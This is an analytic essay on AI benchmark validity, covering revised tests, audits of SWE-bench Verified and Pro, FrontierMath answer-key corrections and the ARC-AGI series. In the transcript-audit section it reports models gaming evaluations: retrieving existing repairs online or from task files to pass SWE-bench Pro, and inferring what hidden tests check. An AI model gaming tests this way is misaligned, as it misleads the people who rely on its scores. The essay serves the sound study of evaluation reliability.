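Giving every model the same practice before a test is itself a revision of the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, because existing tests often ranked the same models in contradictory ways. The practice brought the rankings into closer agreement, but it also changed what the tests measured. The researchers acknowledge this when they say they are comparing the models' potential. A model that does well after the practice may not be able to do the task without it.

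The same model can also get very different scores when trained on different sets of reasoning problems, as *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out. For MMLU, the official training material mostly covers reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Test makers who use this method should therefore choose and publish the training material before they know which models it favours.

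There may still be good reason to tune every model before the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses competition between developers as a game and proves that under current tests the game has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test gives the game exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their underlying quality. This result depends on the paper's mathematical assumptions, but it suggests that a revised procedure could reduce the reward for preparing specially for a test.

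### Are rankings more trustworthy than scores?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both of the papers on practice, has argued that a test's ranking of models deserves more trust than its scores. He returned to the subject in a new book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because he thinks they are fundamentally broken but have driven progress. The rebuilt ImageNet shows how a flawed benchmark could still drive progress. A researcher who had used the original pictures to choose between two classifiers would usually have chosen correctly, even though both classifiers scored more than ten points lower on the new pictures.

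In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo likens a test to a compass if it ranks models well, and to a certificate if its scores can justify trusting a system. A compass is often enough for developers, because if it misleads them, they waste some training and try again. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs a certificate, because other people may suffer if the score is wrong. Koyejo also warns that rankings can become unreliable. The ImageNet rankings held on harder pictures, but they might not have if some developers had prepared for the test much more than others.

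A stable ranking doesn't show whether a system passed, just as it doesn't when leaks raise every score. If the pass mark on ImageNet had been 75%, at least 30 of the classifiers would have passed with the original pictures and none with the new ones, although their order was nearly the same. Models can also keep their ranking while their performance relative to people changes. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, the best classifier was roughly level with the average person on one set of pictures and clearly behind on the other.

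### Changing the numbers in a problem

Critics can also keep the original problems and change their details. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. Models generally scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of 100 new problems to the next. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

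Critics objected that chance alone would produce much of this variation. If a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem of this kind, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Across 50 sets, most scores should fall between 84% and 96%, even if changing the names and numbers makes no difference to the model. The original problems are also just one set of 100, so a model that scored 93% on them and averaged 90% on the altered sets might have been lucky on the originals.

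Luck is a poor explanation if nearly every model's score falls, but the drop could still have an innocent cause. If the new numbers are larger, the arithmetic is harder, and people would make more mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by matching the size of the answers in GSM1k to those in the original test. A critic who swaps numbers should do the same, or give the new versions to people and check whether their scores also fall.

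In a second experiment, *GSM-Symbolic* added an irrelevant remark to each problem, which had much larger effects. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Scores fell by as much as 65 points, far too much to be chance.

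This is good evidence that the models of 2024 were easily misled, but it isn't clear why. They may have failed to recognize that size doesn't affect the count, or they may have treated the small kiwis as relevant because most school problems only mention details that matter. The second mistake misinterprets the question. People could make it too, so testing them on the same problems would show how much of the drop in scores is specific to models.

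### Puzzles that nobody could solve

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, used puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the solution longer. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3.

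On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The researchers concluded that reasoning models can handle harder puzzles before they fail, but eventually face "the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

A reply published the same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the experiments did not separate reasoning from the ability to type out a long answer. It also recommends checking whether a puzzle has a solution before testing models on it. The reply's human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

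The second point concerned a puzzle in which several pairs of people have to cross a river by boat, and nobody may be with another pair's protector unless their own protector is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers had included these unsolvable versions and counted the models' failures on them as wrong answers, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

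This fault didn't explain all of the failures. The models also did badly on river crossings with as few as three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. The critics were right to throw out the impossible puzzles, but the failures on solvable ones still counted.

The argument about long answers is harder to assess. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Suppose a model uses about 10 tokens, or fragments of words, to write each move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

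| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Chance of making no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 300 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | practically 0% |

Some of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a full answer with 13 or more disks, so zero scores on those puzzles aren't evidence about reasoning. But the reasoning models had already collapsed at around 10 disks, where the answer would have fitted easily. The limit could fully explain the failures only if the models used most of their tokens before answering, and the paper reports that they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse.

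An early version of the reply overstated the importance of the token limit. It assumed that the length of the answer grows with the square of the number of moves, so that 64,000 tokens would run out at about 7 or 8 disks, close to where the models had failed. But each move needs to appear in the answer only once.

The last column of the table suggests another explanation. The researchers gave credit only for a complete solution, so a small, constant rate of slips would look like a sudden collapse as the puzzles got longer. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks but 2% of those with 12, without reaching any limit on its reasoning. This is still a weakness for tasks that need thousands of correct steps. But it differs from being unable to work out what to do, and a person writing down 4,095 moves from memory would probably have it too.

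The reply also reports a test that avoided long answers by asking models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several models wrote a correct one. This fixed the problem with the output limit but changed what the test measured. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have remembered it, and writing a procedure isn't the same as following it for 32,767 moves. The correct programs show that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, even though the original test showed that they couldn't carry out the solution move by move.

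Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles later in 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around 8 disks, even when they could give the answer in stages. So the critics were right that the river-crossing failure came largely from the test, but the Tower of Hanoi failure came at least partly from the models, as the original researchers had argued.

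These models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones. Many current systems can also write and run programs. Such a system needs only a few lines of code to list every move for 15 disks, so its score will depend on whether the rules allow code. If researchers forbid code after a system has passed with it, they have changed the test conditions. They may have a good reason, such as wanting to measure step-by-step accuracy, but the system can still solve the puzzle with its usual tools.

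### Checking the revised test

A revised test needs validation before anyone uses it to overturn an earlier pass. The river crossings show why someone should confirm that every item has an answer. Someone should also check whether the method of choosing items has made them harder, as it did with the ImageNet pictures. It also helps to test systems that the suspected fault couldn't have affected. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and another old language model whose training data predated GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the old and new problems. These models were weak at mathematics, though, so their scores had little room to fall.

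The most useful check is often to give the altered items to people under the same conditions. If people's scores stay the same while a model's score falls, the cause is probably something about the model. If both fall, the new test may just be harder. In Shankar and colleagues' data on the new ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points and the average person lost 0.6, so pictures that were harder for everyone can explain only a small part of the classifier's drop.

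The comparison is less clear when people's scores also fall. Suppose people drop from 95% to 85% on the altered items and a model drops from 90% to 78%. The model has lost 12 points and people have lost 10, so the model's performance seems to have fallen slightly more. But people now make three times as many mistakes as before, while the model makes just over twice as many, so by that measure people's performance fell more. Both calculations are reasonable, and a critic who has seen the scores can choose whichever supports their view. Critics should therefore say which one they will use before they run the test.

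## Audits of test items, graders and transcripts

Anyone who builds a second test has to show that it is as fair as the first. The alternative is to keep the original test and audit its items, the grader that marks the answers, or the transcripts, which record what a model did on each item. In 2026, audits of two programming tests and a mathematics test found faults in a large share of the items. Some faults had made scores too low, and others too high.

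Auditors can also use the number of broken items to work out a noise ceiling, the highest score an honest solver could expect. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of a test's 100 items, someone who answers everything correctly will score 90%. A score of 97% on that test is a reason to look for leaked answers.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench takes its problem reports from finished work and checks whether a model has fixed each problem using the tests that came with the original programmer's repair.

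This makes grading automatic, but as OpenAI points out, programmers write such tests to check one particular repair, not to define what any correct repair would have to do. A model that solves the problem in another way can fail. Problem reports are also part of a conversation between people who know the project, so they often leave out things the tests require.

OpenAI had already removed many faulty items when it made SWE-bench Verified in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks, out of the test's 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

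The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only one way of writing the repair could pass. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of code has to handle Python's type hints. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The problem report never mentions it, so a working repair that uses any other name fails immediately.

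Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for things their descriptions didn't ask for. One task came from a repair to a mathematics library that fixed three separate problems with the same function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two.

### The noise ceiling on SWE-bench Verified

The audit implies that about 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 tasks were broken. If an honest solver fails all of these and solves everything else, its score is

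(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, so a better model could gain only about 14 more. Most of the missing 19% probably consisted of tasks that nobody could do from the information given, though before the audit a reader could easily have taken them for tasks that models couldn't yet do. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page of results from the research group's database, lists 83% as the best score on the test, which is very close to the ceiling.

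The 83.6% ceiling is a rough estimate. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of them may be broken too. If o3 had learned an unstated function name from its training data, it would have passed a task that a solver without that knowledge would fail, and OpenAI would not have reviewed the task. The true ceiling would then be lower. It could also be higher, because a few of the 82 tasks may be passable with a good guess about what the original programmer did.

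OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't requested in the problem report. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and wrote that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The pass is therefore poor evidence that the model could have repaired the code from the report alone, although a programmer who knew the later version might have done the same.

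OpenAI then checked every task on the test for memorised repairs. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the answer and up to 15 turns of conversation to draw details out of three other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a repair when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could have given answers away by accident, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

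These results show that all three companies' models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the test, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. But we can't conclude that memory explains the rise without knowing how many of the 31 the earlier models had also solved.

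Of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping the test, strict grading makes a model's score too low and memorised answers make it too high. If the 31 tasks are among the 82 broken ones, a model that scored 80.9% and passed those 31 would have solved about 89% of the sound tasks, while a model with the same score that passed none of the broken ones would have solved about 97%. Either model would be better at the sound tasks than its score suggests, unless memorised answers helped it there too. The audit gives good reason to stop using small gains near the ceiling to measure progress, but much less reason to doubt that the models could do most of the work on the test.

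### SWE-bench Pro and a score above the ceiling

OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, had released this test with longer and more varied tasks, 731 of them public. In OpenAI's probes, no model could reproduce a complete repair from the test. But Scale AI had also built the items automatically from the history of software projects, so the graders were likely to have the same weakness. In July 2026, after the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation.

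The audit began with an automated filter, which looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all the tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

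That suggests a ceiling of about 70%, ten points below the best score. The best score is higher partly because some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass, and these tasks should not lower an honest solver's score. The table separates them from the rest.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
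| Other broken tasks, which can reject a correct repair | about 170 | about 180 |
| Ceiling if a solver fails every broken task | 73% | 66% |
| Ceiling if weak tests do no harm | 77% | 75% |

The two reviews differ by 49 tasks overall, but by only about 10 on the tasks whose tests can reject a correct repair. Most of their disagreement is about weak tests, which are harder to notice because they cause no visible failure.

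A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even with the higher ceilings, between 26 and 36 of those passes must have come on tasks where the auditors thought a correct repair could fail. Models could have passed them by remembering the original repair, finding it during the test, or guessing the unstated requirements. Some of the tasks may also not have been broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of them. The filter may have been very accurate, or reviewers who knew that a task had been flagged may have been too quick to find fault with it. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by including some tasks that the filter had not flagged.

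Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate ability at the same time. The 80.3% score on SWE-bench Pro, for example, included some passes that models hadn't earned and left out some that they had, and no single correction to the total can fix both errors.

### What the transcripts showed

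A score doesn't show whether a model worked out a fix itself or found an existing one. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an attempt to find out by reading transcripts. Jain works at Cursor, which sells AI coding agents. Cursor built an AI auditor to read all 731 transcripts that Claude Opus 4.8 produced on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. Cursor gave the auditor the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt had passed.

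It judged that the model had retrieved an existing repair in 63% of its successful attempts. The tasks come from real projects that fixed these problems years ago, so the repairs are often online, and some were also in the files supplied with the task. Cursor then blocked access to both sources and reran the test, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

A critic who had only the transcripts would have withdrawn far too much credit. A score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and the model had retrieved a repair in 63% of those, or about 401. Refusing credit for all 401 would leave 236 passes and a score of 32%. But with the repairs out of reach, the model still solved about 534 tasks. Assuming that it didn't solve any tasks it had failed the first time, it must have solved about 300 of the 401 without looking up the answer. So in roughly three-quarters of the cases where the model had retrieved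 a repair, it didn't need to.

The score of 73.0% is also just below the 75–77% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. This fits the idea that looking up answers had raised scores above the ceiling, although the model may still have remembered some repairs from training.

Closing access could also have lowered the score by removing legitimate help, since the models lost nearly all of the internet, including documentation that a programmer would normally read. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point under the same restrictions, which suggests that documentation didn't matter much. But a newer model may make better use of documentation as well as of leaked repairs. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Jain notes that models tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

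Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%. On a related test in several programming languages, it went from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. The rankings changed a lot because some models looked for answers much more than others did. In the older studies of image and language tests, leaked training data had barely changed the rankings.

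The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found the same problem when it adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard, and corrected its own copy of the test. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways around the restrictions. It also shows that scores can depend heavily on the harness even without leaked repairs. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% under a basic harness and 52.1% under OpenAI's own, a difference about as large as the one Cursor found for Opus 4.8.

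Whether looking up a repair counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. A programmer who found an existing fix would normally use it, and an employer would be pleased. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. The score becomes misleading when people read it as evidence that a model can solve problems nobody has solved yet. Revising the test is legitimate if the testers withdraw only that claim and announce that they have changed the conditions. It would be unfair to say that the model can't do the job under the original rules.

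Transcript audits can also be wrong. An AI auditor may mistake a repair that resembles the original for a copy of it, and Jain gives no error rate. Kapoor and colleagues note that the records of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens and automated checks may miss important behaviour. Rerunning the test with access closed gives stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on the auditor's judgement.

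### The FrontierMath correction

The audit of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, led to higher scores. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a grader compares this with the stored answer. Lucky guesses are very rare, but a mistake in the stored answer or the wording of the problem can make correct work score zero.

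Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) estimated how much of the test current models could solve. Epoch pooled more than 120 runs of different models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It predicted that endless repetition would not push this above 70%. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Allowing for 10% to be safe, it concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for current models.

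The real share of faulty problems was much larger. In May 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch promised new scores once people had checked them. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

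In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems (43%) had errors. The remaining 57% matches the share of problems that models had solved at least once by October 2025, though this may be partly a coincidence, since models could have got credit on some of the faulty problems. The error rate is more than enough to account for the 20% of problems that had seemed too hard, so much of what looked like a limit of the models was probably due to errors in the answer key.

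Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. On Tier 4, an older model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 13% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* now lists it at 20%. Another older model, GPT-5.2, scored 17% on the old version at its highest standard effort setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, which reported on Epoch's tests. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5.2 at 32% but doesn't give the setting.

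| Model | Old version (48 private problems) | Old passes, with 7 problems removed | Corrected version (41 private problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 problems) | 15% | 20% (about 8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% (8 problems) | 20% | 32% (about 13) |

The middle column shows what the scores would have been if Epoch had only deleted the worst problems and the models had kept their old passes. Deletion alone accounts for a small part of the rise. The rest comes from problems that the models got right once the errors were gone, plus some luck. Luck matters on a test this small because a single problem is worth more than two points.

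The correction also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. Epoch announced the new version together with the results of Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* had reported scores of 52.4% and 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old version. Someone who compared these scores directly would mistake the effect of the corrections for part of Fable 5's improvement over GPT-5.5 Pro.

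This is a good example of a principled revision, although a sceptic might call it moving the goalposts because correcting the answers raised the models' scores. A wrong answer in the key is wrong whoever takes the test. Epoch had also said in 2025 that it collected errors and would update the test from time to time, and it kept the old version online with a list of changes. The best Tier 4 score that Epoch lists has since reached 100%, which is further evidence that the correction worked, because a model is very unlikely to match a wrong answer on problems like these unless it has seen the key.

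An audit of the answer key doesn't catch every fault, though. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. The answer was right, and a mathematician would have been glad to find the paper, but the problem was easier than its Tier 4 rating implied.

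A test can avoid errors in its answer key by using machine-checked proofs instead. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them, and the others solved none. Auditors of such a test can concentrate on whether the Lean version of each problem matches the original.

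### Auditing only the failures

If auditors check only a model's failures, their corrections can only raise its score, even when every fault they find is real. Checking only its passes has the opposite effect.

OpenAI's review of the graders on SWE-bench Verified was biased towards raising scores, because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. It was bound to miss weak tests that passed o3's incomplete repairs. The search for memorised answers covered every task but could only count against the models. OpenAI therefore looked for both kinds of error, but didn't apply the same check to passes and failures.

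It would have helped if the engineers had also reviewed 60 tasks chosen at random from the 362 that o3 solved consistently. If they had found no faults, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 362, or about 18 tasks, were faulty. Reviewing 60 tasks would have taken less than half the work of reviewing the 138.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro was more even-handed. Its filter covered all the tasks, and its categories included faults that help models as well as faults that hurt them. Cursor's audit was more even-handed still, because its auditor read every transcript without knowing which attempts had passed. However, it looked for only one kind of fault, so a model that worked out a correct repair but failed because the test was too strict received no credit.

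Epoch's review covered all of FrontierMath, but AI-assisted reviews can still be lopsided. If a reviewing model detects errors mainly when its own answer differs from the key, it will find them mostly on problems that models fail and miss cases where models give the same wrong answer as the key. Human checking of the flagged problems removes false alarms but can't catch errors in problems the model never flagged.

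A smaller correction in January 2026 was one-sided. Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran the corrected problem only on models that had scored above 10%, as it discloses in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. This probably did little harm, because weak models were unlikely to solve the problem and it was worth only about two points. The same page shows that technical errors can also affect scores. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, 8 of the 48 attempts ran into technical errors, and the procedure generally marked such attempts as wrong.

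### Who did the auditing

OpenAI sells coding models, so it had a stake in which coding test people used. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at 74% on SWE-bench Verified and a model that Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier at 77%, which gave OpenAI a motive to retire the test. But OpenAI's announcement used its own model as the first example of contamination, and the company later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which was embarrassing. It also had a motive not to make coding scores look too low, because it uses them in its safety decisions.

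OpenAI's record-keeping was weaker. The February announcement describes some of the faulty tasks but gives no scores that exclude the 82 broken ones, so readers can't compare the leading models on the rest. OpenAI also recommended the replacement test before giving it the kind of audit the old test had just failed.

Cursor has similarly mixed interests. It sells its own models, so it benefits from a finding that rival models look up answers, and Jain uses the finding to argue for private tests such as Cursor's CursorBench. Yet Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Others can also check the SWE-bench Pro results fairly easily, since the tasks are public and anyone with access to the models can rerun them while keeping the repairs out of the models' reach.

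FrontierMath is harder to check because nearly all of its problems are private. OpenAI paid for the test, and it commissioned and owns the first 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement, and that Epoch should have been more open with them. OpenAI can see the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the old Tiers 1–3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. No other AI company has this access.

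Epoch AI looked for signs that OpenAI's models had benefited from the company's access to some of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of those whose solutions it couldn't. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the check could have missed a substantial advantage. Only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 had hidden solutions, so the 95% interval for the Tier 1–3 gap runs from a score about 5 points lower on the problems with visible solutions to one about 25 points higher.

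The correction of June 2026 provides some further evidence that GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 had not relied on a memorised answer key. A model that had memorised the old key should have lost marks wherever Epoch changed an answer, but both models' scores rose. The evidence is limited because some of the corrections changed only the wording of a problem. The correction doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI either, since an Anthropic model topped the new table.

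Outsiders still have to trust Epoch about the 135 corrections, because only 12 of the problems are public. Epoch has since begun to audit benchmarks more generally, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. An auditor who neither made the test nor sells the models would have less to gain from the result, but would need permission to see the private problems.

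## A test series revised after each pass: ARC-AGI

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath without changing the test's purpose, but ARC-AGI's developers go further and replace the whole test. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that he co-founded, released a second set in March 2025 and a third, made of small video games, in March 2026. AI systems have now done very well on all three, and the foundation is working on a fourth. ARC Prize also publishes what it expects to happen, so outsiders can compare its statements before and after each pass. This comparison is useful because a critic could object that the foundation will never let a machine win.

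### What the puzzles are meant to measure

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, or, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts it, how quickly you can learn them. Skill alone isn't enough, because a developer can get a machine to play chess well by giving it millions of practice games. In simplified form, Chollet's 2019 paper scores a learner that masters a task by

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

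and averages this over many tasks. The numerator is larger when the task is less like anything the learner has practised. If two players start with the same knowledge and get equally good at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 2,000, the first is more intelligent.

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public training puzzle, the first grid is three squares by three and the second is nine by nine. The rule replaces each coloured square with a copy of the whole first grid, and each black square with an empty block of the same size. A small plus sign becomes a large plus sign made of five small ones.

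Every puzzle has a different rule, and the solver gets two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* explains that the puzzles assume only "core knowledge" that children typically have before age four, such as simple counting and the idea of an object. ARC Prize scores commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles, which are unpublished but are sent to the companies' servers during testing. It keeps a fully private set for competitions.

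### OpenAI's o3 and the first version

In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet noted that language models' scores had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The prize required a score of 85% from an efficient, open-source system, so o3 didn't qualify.

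In his 2019 paper, Chollet proposed that if a solver reached human level on the test, people could program it to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human-like intelligence, using only a few examples. He also admitted that nobody had yet established the test's validity. In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that scored about 80% would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet said it quite possibly would, but that he would really like to see that score from a model trained only on core knowledge.

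In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and credited o3 with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. But he wrote that passing the test did not amount to AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

Critics can fairly point to the interview, in which Chollet went much further than he did in December. Defenders can reply that he attached a condition, and that ARC Prize said repeatedly during 2024 that the test was not an acid test for AGI. I think the defenders are right about ARC Prize's official position, and the critics are right that Chollet's own answer was too loose. Every large language model trains on far more than core knowledge, so if he meant the condition strictly, he should have answered no.

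Two other objections to o3's score concerned its training and its cost. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of o3 without it, so nobody knew how much it had helped. The cost objection was better founded, since Chollet's definition had included efficiency from the start and o3's higher score cost about $4,500 per puzzle. But that objection no longer applied a year later, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle.

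### A harder version in the same format

For the second version, ARC Prize kept the format and set out to make puzzles that resist brute-force search, in which a program tries thousands of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating and recolouring, until one fits the examples. The foundation had already warned in its 2024 technical report that brute force could solve many of the old puzzles. ARC Prize's *Blog* dates that report to 6 December, two weeks before the o3 result. Chollet expected that o3 would score below 30% on the second version, while a smart person could score above 95% without training.

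ARC Prize tested the new puzzles on members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved. It concluded that people could solve 100% of them. This describes a group, and a single person does much worse. Suppose that five people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it. At least two of them will solve

1 − 0.4⁵ − (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴) ≈ 91%

of the puzzles. If the makers drop the other 9%, people have solved 100% of the test, although the average person would get only about 64% of it right. The real average seems to have been similar. The Decoder gives it as 60%, and reported that a system from the company Poetiq had reached 75% using GPT-5.2.

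By then, machines had beaten the average person but not the group, so whether they had passed depends on which comparison is used. Poetiq's score also depended on a harness designed for such puzzles. An earlier version of the harness, which ARC Prize had verified, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. ARC Prize lists such systems in a separate category. Within a few months, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% without the harness.

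### A new form of overfitting

*ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, argues that models had begun to overfit to the hidden puzzles without seeing them. A model that has trained on a lot of public ARC material may do well on the hidden puzzles because the two sets are so similar. The evidence came from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses for those digits, but models receive the grids as digits, and ARC Prize's instructions don't mention colours.

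This shows that the model had learned ARC's format, but not that this raised its score. The report admits that it can't measure the effect or tell whether the companies intended it. A simple test would have been to reassign the digits or replace them with letters, since a model that relied on the familiar format should then do worse. To its credit, ARC Prize didn't use this evidence to cancel any scores, and the same report says that reasoning models had shown some real fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to solve new kinds of problem.

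In 2025, Beger and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles in the same format as ARC, and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface patterns far more often than people's did. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of cases and then often failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with pictures.

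That is a fairer check than most, since it compared models with people and could have found errors in either direction. However, a model may not have used the rule it states, and if an unintended rule fits every example and also gives the right answer, the flaw is partly in the puzzle. The remedy is to write items on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers, as McCoy and colleagues did with sentence pairs.

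### Games without instructions

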